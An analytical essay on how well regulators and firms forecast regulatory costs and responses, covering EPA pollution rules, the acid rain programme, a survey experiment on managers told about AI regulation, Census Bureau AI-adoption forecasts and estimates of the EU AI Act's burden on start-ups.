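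Agencies overestimated costs most consistently for rules that let firms trade permits or pay a charge. They did so for seven of the eight, probably because it is harder to predict what firms will do when they have more choice. Harrington and colleagues admit that economists like to study such rules, so the sample may contain too many of them.

### Thirteen EPA rules

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. It gives as much attention to how firms complied as to what they spent. For ten of the rules, firms complied differently from how the EPA had expected.

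The EPA expected most car plants to meet limits on toxic fumes from painting by installing equipment to capture or destroy them. The manufacturers that researchers surveyed mostly changed the paint instead, which was much cheaper. Some paper mills avoided new equipment by making less bleached paper. The EPA also expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6% of the engines. The railways may have decided to put off the expense and accept higher running costs.

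There was much less evidence on costs. Fraas and colleagues could compare total costs for only three rules. The EPA's forecast was probably too high for two of them and about right for the third, the acid rain programme in its early years. The forecast of cost per unit was probably too high for four rules and too low for two, at least for some of the firms affected. Fraas and colleagues could not say whether EPA forecasts are generally too high or too low.

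The EPA's cost forecast for the Renewable Fuel Standard was too low. The agency expected producers to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but they never did so on a commercial scale. It also expected petrol to cost almost twice as much as ethanol, but the two prices stayed close. An agency that tries to correct its estimates by assuming future innovation can therefore make them worse.

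The version the same researchers published two years later, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), advises agencies to use models of how firms make decisions and to plan, when adopting a rule, how they will later measure its costs. For an AI rule, that would mean deciding in advance which firms to follow and what to ask them.

### Acid rain: industry's forecast, the EPA's and the outcome

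In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations. Companies received allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, which they could sell or save for later years. Public Utilities Fortnightly quoted Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, as saying that industry had predicted a price of about $1,500 per allowance but that allowances were selling for less than $100. If those figures are right, industry had exaggerated the price fifteenfold.

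Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, call such claims "apples-to-oranges" comparisons and put the first forecasts for the full programme at $225 to $500 a ton. The Edison Electric Institute, the power companies' trade association, partly funded their work, but Burtraw (1998) makes a similar criticism in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits of the U.S. Acid Rain Program*.

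Burtraw also collected the forecasts that the government and industry made for each proposal (in billions of 1995 dollars a year).

| | Government forecast | Industry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 bill: scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, at the 50 dirtiest plants | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| 1986 bill: a limit on each company's average emission rate | 3.4–6.2 | 7.5 |
| 1990 law, when fully in force | 1.9–5.5 | 2.4–3.3 |

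Industry's forecasts for the two bills, neither of which became law, were well above the government's. For the 1990 law, the industry figure falls inside the EPA's range. It comes from a 1993 study for the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund. This pattern would be expected if the earlier industry figures were partly strategic, since exaggeration was less useful once Congress had passed the law. But the 1993 forecasters also had three more years of information than the EPA's, which alone could have made them more accurate.

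The EPA forecast that the programme would cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year in its first phase. Fraas and colleagues put the actual cost at about $700 million to $900 million in each of the first two years, so the forecast was about right. The EPA's forecast for the full programme was less accurate. By 1998, one model-based estimate of the eventual cost was $1.0 billion a year, roughly half the low end of the EPA's 1990 range.

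The price of an allowance is a poor measure of this error. Companies could save allowances for later years, so the 1997 price reflected the discounted cost of cutting an extra ton around 2010. The EPA's consultants had forecast that the extra ton would cost $579 to $760 once the law was fully in force. Discounted at 8% a year, that forecast implies a 1997 price of roughly $190 to $250. Allowances sold for $100 to $110 for most of that year, so the forecast was about twice too high, not fifteen times.

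The consultants' forecast may also have been reasonable given what they knew. When researchers ran a later model with 1989 fuel prices and technology, the estimated cost of the extra ton was $560, close to the consultants' lower figure. With 1995 prices and the technology the researchers expected by 2010, it was $291.

At first, many power companies cut their own emissions instead of buying allowances from companies that could cut more cheaply. The same researchers estimated that complying cost power companies $832 million in 1995, about 50% more than the cheapest combination of measures. A forecaster who assumes that every firm will find the cheapest response can therefore underestimate costs, at least in the early years.

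### When an unbiased forecast is usually too high

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) examines ten reviews like the one by Harrington and colleagues. In all of them, forecasts were too high more often than too low, and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost was usually above one. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that neither fact shows bias. A forecasting method is unbiased if its errors cancel out over many rules, which can happen even when most of the forecasts are too high.

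Suppose an agency forecasts that a rule will cost 100. Four times in five the true cost is 80, but one time in five something goes wrong and it is 180. The average true cost is (4 × 80 + 180) ÷ 5, or 100, so the forecast is unbiased even though it is too high 80% of the time. The ratio of forecast to true cost is 1.25 four times in five and 0.56 otherwise, which averages 1.11. A reviewer who counted overestimates or averaged the ratios would wrongly conclude that the agency exaggerates costs.

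The average ratio is misleading even when costs are not skewed. In Simpson's example, the forecast is 100 and the true cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The ratios of forecast to true cost are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 even though the forecast is right on average. The ratio grows without limit as the true cost approaches zero, but it cannot fall below zero however high the cost is.

Regulatory costs are likely to be skewed. Agencies multiply cost per unit by quantity, and the product of two uncertain numbers is usually skewed even if neither number is. For example, if both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.25, but about 60% of products are below that. Innovation may also skew costs, if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally find none and have to pay a great deal.

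This is a strong objection to counting overestimates, but it doesn't fully explain the results for the 25 rules. Harrington and colleagues allowed a 25% margin, so they would have counted the forecast of 100 as accurate when the true cost was 80. The agency in the example would have no overestimates, and underestimates in a fifth of cases. For most forecasts to count as overestimates despite the margin, costs would have to be more skewed, such as 60 in four cases out of five and 260 in the fifth.

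That much skew requires some rules to cost far more than predicted, and the only two rules whose total cost agencies underestimated were small. But Harrington and colleagues judged the accuracy of total cost estimates for just 19 rules. If one rule in 20 were disastrously expensive, a random sample of 19 would contain no such rule about 38% of the time.

A fairer test is to fit a line to actual costs plotted against forecasts. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of one. Simpson did this for 18 rules and got a slope of 0.95, with an intercept too close to zero to be evidence of bias. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with no bias, but also with actual costs nearly a quarter below forecasts.

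The 18 rules are also an odd sample. Eight come from the Netherlands, where good statistics may have made the forecasts unusually accurate, and only one comes from the EPA. In the published version of *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to find bias in limited and noisy data is not a strong argument that there is none.

Forecasts are often inaccurate, whether or not they are biased. Among the 18 rules, the forecast ranged from a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. Simpson also cites a US budget office review of 40 rules with comparable figures, in which agencies' forecasts were too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12. Dividing every forecast by a standard correction would improve some of them and make others much worse.

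### From filters to paperwork

AI rules mostly demand documents, tests and legal judgements, whereas the rules that Harrington and colleagues and Fraas and colleagues studied mostly concern physical pollution. Harrington and colleagues report that official cost estimates routinely include equipment and running costs, only sometimes include legal costs, and leave out managers' time, discouraged investment and slower innovation. These omissions may matter little for a rule that requires a filter, but they could easily make an estimate too low for a rule that mainly takes up the time of lawyers and managers.

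Nobody knows how large the uncounted costs are even for pollution rules. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised total costs by as much as $12. In another study, of 11 industries, each dollar raised total costs by only 80 cents, because firms saved money elsewhere.

Paperwork can become cheaper with practice, as equipment does. Under the car-painting rule, administrative costs were lower than the EPA expected because companies built one database for the whole firm instead of one for each plant. Software that drafts compliance documents might similarly reduce the administrative costs of AI rules. But these costs can also be higher than expected, as they were in the EPA's trading scheme for phasing lead out of petrol.

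The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of five American hazardous waste rules. For three of them, the EPA's cost estimates left out items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because the agency was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and when the EPA later exempted these items, it expected the change to save firms $200 million. Forecasters face the same problem with the EU AI Act, whose cost depends on how many products count as high-risk systems. The cost of uncertainty can also grow after a law takes effect, as it seems to have under the GDPR.

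The finding most likely to apply to AI regulation is that firms comply in ways forecasters don't expect. A company might redesign an AI product so that it falls outside the high-risk category, much as some paper mills moved away from bleached paper. An estimate that multiplied the cost of documentation by the number of high-risk products on sale today would then be too high. It would also omit the cost of the redesign and any loss to customers who preferred the original.

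## Managers told about AI regulation: a survey experiment on adoption

Most of the surveys described so far asked everyone about the same rule, so an analyst could not separate the rule's effect on the answers from other influences. An experiment can do this by showing randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the law and comparing their answers. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, did this with American managers in August 2019. Managers who had just read about regulation planned to use AI in fewer parts of their business.

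The researchers recruited through SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, and received 2,610 responses. They dropped people who weren't managers, who worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, who admitted to not paying full attention, or who finished implausibly fast. That left 1,245 managers, about 70% of them senior or middle managers and the rest owners or top executives. They worked in healthcare (42.5%), retail and wholesale (38.9%), or cars, transport and distribution (18.6%). They took about seven minutes on average to complete the survey.

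The managers' answers about current AI use look too high. About 77% said their workplace already used machine learning, and 74% said it used software that processes human language. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts official data from late 2023, four years later, in which only 3% to 5% of firms in every size class used AI. The official question was narrower, covering only AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Some managers may have counted any clever software as AI, or wanted to seem up to date.

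### What the managers read

Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting and that 47% of companies had built AI into at least one business process. Each manager then read one of five randomly assigned paragraphs, with about 250 managers reading each.

| Group | Content of the second paragraph |
|---|---|
| Control | AI's potential is vast but most organisations have far to go, and managers must think about strategy, transparency, biased data, safety and privacy |
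| General AI law | A new Algorithmic Accountability Act, expected in 2020, will make firms disclose how they build and use AI and how it affects safety, bias, privacy and other matters |
| Industry agency | Healthcare: the drug regulator plans to approve AI products before sale. Retail: the consumer protection agency will probably make firms assess and disclose AI's effects. Cars and transport: the road safety agency prefers voluntary guidance |
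| Existing law | Negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to AI, so firms can be liable for harm it causes |
| Privacy law | From 2020 a Californian law will make firms disclose how they use and store personal data, and other states should follow |

Next, the managers said in how many business processes they would adopt AI the following year, from 0 to "10 or more". They gave an AI budget in dollars and divided it among six kinds of spending. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues on a five-point scale and answered questions about innovation and hiring.

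### What changed

The figures below compare each group with the control group, after adjusting for differences in the managers and their firms. An asterisk marks effects whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Group | Processes adopting AI | Share of AI budget for strategy (percentage points) | Importance of safety (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55* | +3.0* | +0.24* |
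| Industry agency | −0.39 | +2.2 | +0.30* |
| Existing law | −0.62* | +2.7 | +0.25* |
| Privacy law | −0.44* | +0.4 | +0.19* |

The average manager planned to adopt AI in 3.4 processes, so the general law reduced planned adoption by about 16%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a fall of about 1.06 processes to a fall of 0.04. Managers' answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The standardised effect was d = 0.2, less than a third of the 0.66 by which treatments in psychologists' experiments changed intentions.

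Reading about regulation did not measurably change the total AI budget, but the budget figures are so noisy that reading about the general law could have halved or doubled budgets without the researchers detecting it. Some respondents may have answered in thousands of dollars. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the AWS report, in which European firms that were confused about the AI Act planned to invest 28% less than firms that understood it.

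Managers told about AI regulation gave a larger share of the budget to developing an AI strategy, and took most of this from staff training and buying AI products. They also planned to hire more managers, though only the existing-law and privacy texts clearly had this effect. If firms did the same under a real law, officials who looked only at total spending would miss the change.

Safety was the only ethical issue that all four texts made more important to managers. The largest effect, 0.30 standard deviations, would move an average manager to about the 62nd percentile of the control group. Two texts clearly raised the importance managers gave to privacy, and one did so for transparency. The evidence on bias is weaker, since only the agency text had a noticeable effect and the confidence interval for that effect just included zero. No text clearly changed concern about layoffs.

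The main results on adoption, budgets, innovation, ethics and staffing include 92 comparisons with the control group, of which 13 are statistically significant at the 5% level. If regulation had no effect on any answer, about five would be significant by chance. The three effects on adoption and four on safety are more convincing than an isolated result because they are all in the same direction.

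### Is a general law more off-putting than an industry rule?

Lee and colleagues concluded that industry-specific regulation reduces adoption less than general regulation does. Their evidence is that the general text had a statistically significant effect and the agency text didn't. That comparison is misleading, because an effect that just misses significance can be almost as large as one that reaches it. The two effects differ by 0.17 processes, and with groups this size the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gap. The largest effect came from the existing-law text, which announced nothing new.

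The results by industry also fit the conclusion poorly. In retail, both the general text and the text about the consumer protection agency reduced planned adoption by about a fifth. In cars and transport, no text reduced it. Healthcare was the only industry where the agency text, which was about the drug regulator, reduced planned adoption much less than the general text did (about 3% against 16%). Healthcare firms already deal with that regulator, so news of another of its rules may have worried them less. That would be a reason to expect smaller effects from familiar regulators, but not from industry rules in general.

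The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), no longer makes this claim in its abstract. It emphasises a trade-off in which managers who read about regulation care more about ethical issues but plan to adopt less AI. The wording had already become more careful during 2019. Lee and colleagues' September draft stated that AI regulation reduces adoption, but by November they attributed the effect to information about regulation.

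### When bias cancels

The managers' stated plans were probably inflated, like their reports of current AI use. But inflated answers can still give an accurate comparison between groups. Suppose that T is the average number of processes in which a group will really adopt AI, and B is the average amount by which its members overstate this. Using 1 for a group that read about regulation and 0 for the control group, the measured effect is

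(T₁ + B₁) − (T₀ + B₀) = (T₁ − T₀) + (B₁ − B₀)

The first bracket on the right is the true effect. If boasting and optimism inflate both groups' answers by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the measured effect is correct, even though both averages are wrong. Random assignment makes this more plausible, because the groups should contain similar numbers of boasters and optimists.

Managers could also all overstate their future adoption by the same proportion. If they all claim twice what they will do, the measured gap of 0.55 processes is twice the true gap, but the 16% reduction is still correct. So a forecaster should probably apply the percentage from an experiment like this one to a baseline from better data, such as official figures on AI use.

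Comparing groups doesn't cancel out bias in their answers if the text they read changes that bias. In the Milwaukee hiring study, the gap between employers' stated willingness to hire and their behaviour was larger for black applicants than for white ones, so their answers didn't show the racial difference in their behaviour. The manager experiment could have had a similar problem, because a manager who reads about a strict new law and is then asked about AI adoption can guess that the researchers expect a lower number.

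The control text adds to this problem because only the control group read that AI's potential was vast. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from encouraging that group rather than discouraging the others. A sixth group that read only the shared first paragraph would have shown how large that part is.

Strategic answers could also bias the comparison, since only managers who have read about a rule have a reason to protest against it. If one in ten of those who read about the general law had answered zero in protest instead of a typical 3.4, the group's average would have fallen by 0.34, more than half the measured effect. Managers in an anonymous online survey have less reason to protest this way than members of a trade association, but the researchers can't rule it out.

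Managers who read the privacy text rated safety as more important than the control group did, even though the control text mentioned safety and the privacy text did not. This counts against the simplest version of the problem, in which managers just echo what they have read.

### Information about a law and the law itself

Even an unbiased comparison would measure only the effect of reading a paragraph. All the managers, including the control group, were already subject to negligence and employment law. The existing-law text reduced planned adoption by reminding them of this, so an impact assessment can't count that reduction as a cost of any new rule. Managers might return to their old plans if they later forgot the reminder or a lawyer told them the risk was small.

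The general text also simplified the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2019, by leaving out which firms it covered. The bill applied to firms with annual receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers. The clearest fall in planned adoption, about 19%, was at firms with revenue below $10 million, most of which the bill would have exempted. The fall at large firms, about 11%, was not clearly different from zero. Officials might see a smaller response if they told small firms that the rule didn't apply to them, although some firms would probably still misunderstand it.

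The managers' answers about the Act can't be checked against their behaviour, because the Act did not take effect in 2020. Congress was still debating a later version when the researchers summarised their work in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, which notes that the findings concern intent, not actual behaviour. The Californian privacy law did take effect, but the government's regular survey of AI use by businesses began only in September 2023, too late to show any resulting change.

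The closest evidence Lee and colleagues cite on what happened after regulation took effect is about privacy laws. They interpret it as showing that most of these laws slowed technology adoption and reduced innovation. The GDPR's effects on data storage and computing also fit that pattern. This evidence supports the direction of the managers' answers but not the 16% figure, because a law about personal data restricts some uses of AI much more than others.

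### Scaling the effect down

As an illustration, a forecaster could scale down the managers' answers using the ratio from Webb and Sheeran's experiments, in which treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The managers' stated reduction of 0.55 processes under the general law would then become 0.55 × (0.36 ÷ 0.66) = 0.30 processes, or about 9%. The lowest and highest ratios from the other meta-analyses of health behaviour give reductions of about 5% and 10%.

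These numbers may not be reliable, because the ratio comes from individuals trying to exercise more or eat better, and those treatments strengthened intentions, whereas reading about regulation weakened them. Cancelling an AI project takes less effort than starting to exercise, so firms might be more likely to follow through on a decision to cut back. But a manager who planned nine uses of AI and now plans seven might never have carried out more than two, in which case the cancelled plans make no difference.

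The ratio also corrects only for people who don't act on their intentions. It doesn't correct for managers who guessed what the researchers expected or answered in protest, or for the difference between reading a paragraph about a law and being subject to one. Inspectors, customers and lawyers would keep reminding firms of a real law, which could make its effect larger than the managers predicted.

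### Two recent experiments

A stronger test would link each respondent's answers to a record of what their firm did. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) came close to this with German tax advisers. Information about automation raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, or 13%. The researchers then linked the survey responses to job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found no effect on whether firms had posted a vacancy. The information had not changed the advisers' hiring plans either, so their answers and behaviour on hiring agreed.

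The researchers take the rise in adoption plans as evidence that firms will use more AI. But the job advertisements can't confirm this because they measure hiring, which the information did not affect. Linking the survey to software purchases would have made the test more informative. The experiment also concerned automation, not regulation.

In *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), Weisstanner and van Kersbergen surveyed managers at Danish firms and gave some of them information about AI's economic consequences and its regulation. The information partly increased firms' stated concern about AI but didn't significantly change their policy preferences. The American managers also became more concerned after reading a short text. The Danish study tested views about policy, not adoption plans, so it can't confirm the fall in planned adoption, but it suggests that a few sentences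 can change how worried managers say they are more easily than what they want the government to do.

In the Danish survey, firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose regulation, even though they were more likely to express concern about AI. If the same is true in America, the firms best able to forecast their response to an AI rule also have the strongest motive to exaggerate it.

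### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

Researchers can check firms' predictions that don't depend on a hypothetical rule, such as the six-month forecasts of AI use in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses at a time and received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

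Forecasts made since November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question, can be compared with later responses to the same wording. Each expected share below is the share using AI at the time of the forecast plus the increase that firms forecast.

| Forecast made | Share using AI then | Share expected in six months | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21% | just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |
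| January 2026 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 21.7% in July 2026 |
| July 2026 | 21.7% | 24.5% | 24.6% by early October 2026 |

The first forecast comes from Goldschlag's analysis for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. The next two come from WeWork's figures in CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, and the October reading is from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

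A forecast of no change made in January 2026 would have been off by 4.0 percentage points six months later, while the firms were off by 0.7. Their forecasts therefore contained information about growth.

Firms also seem able to anticipate changes in the pace of AI adoption. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use began to rise faster.

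In July 2026, though, firms' forecasts were too low. They expected use to rise by 2.8 points by January 2027, but use had already risen by 2.9 points in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October. Individual readings are noisy, but if the rise is real, firms reached their six-month forecast in about three months. CRE Daily had interpreted the lower July expectations as a sign that adoption was slowing.

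The accurate national forecast also hides errors in parts of the economy. In late 2025, manufacturers, wholesalers and educational services expected their use of AI to rise by 5 to 6 points, while finance and professional services expected about 3. TechInformed reports that by the second quarter of 2026, AI use in finance and professional services had grown more than they expected. From January to July, most size groups used less AI than they had forecast. A forecast that is accurate for the whole country could therefore mislead an official who wants to know how a rule would affect banks.

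The bureau could also check whether the firms that expected to adopt AI were the ones that did. It surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year, so it could match a firm's forecast with its answer 24 weeks later. That would give the follow-through rate and the share of firms that adopted AI without expecting to. If the bureau also described a proposed rule to a random selection of these firms, it could repeat the manager experiment and see what the firms later did. Describing the rule could change what they did, so the difference between the groups would still measure the effect of being told about the rule.

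Businesses have more trouble predicting what AI will do for them than whether they will use it. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with later results in their industries. TechInformed reports that in industries where firms had wanted to automate workers' tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries. Results matched firms' stated reasons best in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products, since productivity there grew relatively faster.

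Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The two groups predicted opposite effects on employment, so an assessment that relied on only one of them could get the direction wrong.

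## The EU AI Act: predicted burdens, threats to leave and what followed

Unlike the bill that managers read about in the American experiment, which never took effect, the EU AI Act became law in August 2024. By then, officials, start-ups and large developers had spent three years predicting its effects. Most of those predictions concern the duties on high-risk systems, which firms don't have to meet until December 2027 at the earliest.

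### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes with examples. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because developers can build them into systems at any level. The dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original deadlines come from National Law Review and the timeline the Commission published before changing them.

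| Category | Examples | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Eight bans in force since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, began on 2 December 2026 |
| High risk because of its use | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
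| High risk as part of a regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Duties begin on 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duties to be open about the use of AI since 2 August 2026. Some older content generators had until 2 December |
| Minimal risk | Most AI systems | No duties specific to this level |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

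According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay arose because many countries were late in setting up the authorities and inspection bodies that the Act requires, and the technical standards that show firms how to comply were also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

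Researchers can't yet check predictions about how firms will respond to the high-risk duties, because the duties haven't begun. A firm that hasn't left Europe over them may still do so in 2028. But firms can move abroad or drop a product before the duties begin, and researchers can look for that now.

### How the Commission estimated the burden

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its impact assessment relied on a study it had commissioned. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,667 written answers and 408 position papers from a public consultation. It estimated the costs separately, without relying on what firms said they would do, by identifying the activities each requirement would create, estimating how long they would take, and converting that time into money.

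They did this for five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported the result as 17% of total AI investment. The Commission treated €170,000 as the average cost of a system, and 17% of that is about €29,000.

The Commission's figures were much lower. It expected the developer of such a system to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to have the result verified, together 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The 17% figure applies to a developer that starts from nothing. The officials assumed that careful developers would do much of the work without a law, and they counted human oversight as a cost to the system's user. As with the American pollution rules, the size of the forecast depended on what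 officials thought firms would do anyway.

The same assumption caused a dispute over quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. The Act requires them for developers of high-risk AI systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left out the cost of setting one up because most companies making AI systems already had one, and said that including it would be "misleading". Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included it and got a much higher total.

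The staff's argument is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which probably has a quality system already, but weak for a start-up with four employees. Estimates that the Commission had obtained put the cost for a firm of 50 people without such a system at €193,000 to €330,050, including the checks on one product. If one developer in ten is in that position, each sells a single product, and the rest pay what the Commission predicted, the average cost rises by roughly €18,000 to €32,000. Even the lower figure is more than the Commission's whole estimate.

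### The share of systems that are high-risk

The total burden also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The impact assessment put the share at 5% to 15%. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, gave the figure as 10% in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). He argued that the definition of high-risk was too broad for the share to be that low, and asked the Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment.

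The officials had chosen the high-risk uses by screening existing lists, including one of 132 AI uses drawn up for an international standards report. They checked each use against criteria such as how severe the harm could be and whether people could opt out. This method can't show how many products serve each use. There might be hundreds of programs that sort CVs and hardly any that score exams. Working out what percentage of products are high-risk would mean counting products or assuming a number.

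The best-known challenge to the 5% to 15% estimate is the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business. In October and November 2022, appliedAI surveyed 113 start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and reported that 33% to 50% of their systems could be high-risk. The lower figure covers start-ups that chose "high-risk", and the upper one seems to add those that were unsure.

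The Commission's estimate covers all AI systems, while appliedAI asked each start-up only about its "flag-ship" use. A company's flagship may be riskier than its other products, and start-ups may work on medicine or recruitment more often than large firms do.

The respondents also classified themselves as high-risk or not. appliedAI writes that 65% had "familiarized themselves" with the Act beforehand, but the questionnaire only asked whether they had heard of it. So about a third hadn't heard of the law before the survey. The questionnaire gave them a short description and a link to the lists of high-risk uses, and they could easily have misclassified themselves in either direction.

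Legislators then changed the definition of high-risk. The final Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, and the 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts. The Commission and the start-ups were both estimating how many systems a draft would cover, so a count of high-risk systems in 2028 won't show which of them was right in 2022.

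### What the start-ups said about costs

appliedAI found that half of the 63 start-ups that estimated their compliance costs gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. It presented this as agreement with the official estimate. But the questionnaire had displayed the official estimates directly above the question. They ran from €159,000, for a firm that already had a quality system, to €330,050 for one that didn't.

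People who have just read a number tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Few of the start-ups had any experience of this kind of work, so many were probably repeating what they had read. One French company with four employees answered that the cost was "not estimable". About a fifth of those who answered expected to pay more than the range they had seen, which is slightly better evidence because they departed from the anchor.

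The survey's interview with a healthcare start-up shows why even a well-informed firm would struggle to predict the AI Act's burden. The company was developing a program that warns doctors when a patient's brain pressure is about to rise. Existing medical device law already required a certificate costing €300,000 to €400,000, with a wait of about 12 months before the assessment could start. The company could not say what the Act would add to this. Its founders were seriously considering giving up high-risk work and concentrating on their music software.

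A firm that responded that way would stay where it was and move into a part of the market with lighter rules, rather than comply or leave Europe. The question about the Act's impact did not offer this as an answer, so a firm planning it would have had to choose another, perhaps "slow down" or "shutdown".

### Eighteen answers

The survey's most quoted result is the share of start-ups that might stop developing AI or leave the EU. It is 16% in the summary but about 12% in the body of the report, and appliedAI does not explain the difference.

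The figures probably have different denominators. The start-ups could choose more than one answer, and the chart gives N=142, although only 113 took part. The 142 is probably the number of answers, since appliedAI reports 239 for another multiple-choice question. Eighteen answers for stopping or relocating would be 12.7% of the 142 answers and 15.9% of the 113 start-ups. This is an inference, and the fit is imperfect because 12.7% would normally round to 13%.

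| Answer | Share reported in the body | Implied number of answers | Share of 113 start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act will slow our development | 51% | 72 | 64% |
| We will stop developing AI, or relocate | about 12% | 18 | 16% |
| The Act will have a positive impact on us | about 16% | 23 | 20% |

If this is right, appliedAI used both denominators in the same part of its summary. It reports that 50% expected the Act to slow innovation, which matches the share of answers, and that 16% might stop or leave, which matches the share of start-ups. A simpler possible explanation is that whoever wrote the summary copied the wrong number, since the next line in the body says that about 16% expected a positive impact.

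The share of start-ups that chose "shutdown" or "relocation" may be lower than 16%, because a company could choose both and be counted twice. The 18 answers could have come from as few as nine companies, or 8% of the sample. The combined figure also doesn't show how many would move their AI work rather than stop it, and the two would have very different consequences for Europe.

The summary omits the start-ups that expected to benefit, so a policymaker who read only the first pages would not learn about them. There were at least as many of these start-ups as potential leavers, whichever denominator is used.

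appliedAI says the start-ups "consider" stopping or relocating, but the questionnaire's options were the firmer statements "We will stop developing AI solutions" and "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU". This makes the answers more suitable for testing whether respondents followed through. They still aren't firm plans, because the question asked what impact respondents foresaw and gave no date.

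The other options may have pushed some firms towards a negative answer. Even the "neutral" option described a loss, with the costs of compliance outweighing the benefits. A firm that expected compliance to bring little trouble and no benefit had no accurate answer to choose.

The sample could also have inflated the figures. According to the survey's appliedAI slides, national AI associations in the six countries distributed the questionnaire, and companies worried about the Act were more likely to spend time on it. The 113 start-ups were about 7% of the roughly 1,600 in Europe in 2019, by one estimate. appliedAI and its partners wanted the law changed, and recommended, among other things, narrowing the high-risk criteria so that only 5% to 15% of systems qualified.

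### Have start-ups left?

Nobody has reported following up with the 113 companies to see what they did. appliedAI could contact at least some of them, because it offered to email the results to respondents who left an address.

appliedAI also surveyed 15 venture capital firms, and one wrote that it had decided to "flip" its first significant high-risk AI investment to the United States because of the risk of such regulation. In a flip, the owners create a new American parent company, and the European company becomes its subsidiary. The firm was reporting a decision it had already made, but this is a single case.

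The most detailed study of such moves is the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026). The consultancy EY contacted 440 companies with European origins, most of which had moved their headquarters abroad. It interviewed founders or executives at 91 of them and used 71 of the interviews. Of those 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to Britain and three elsewhere.

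All 71 firms had moved only partly. Most had set up an American parent company and hired sales staff in the US, while their engineers stayed in the EU. In some cases the American company was largely a shell for investors and customers. An analyst using a company register would count these firms as departures, but one counting engineers would count most of them as still in Europe.

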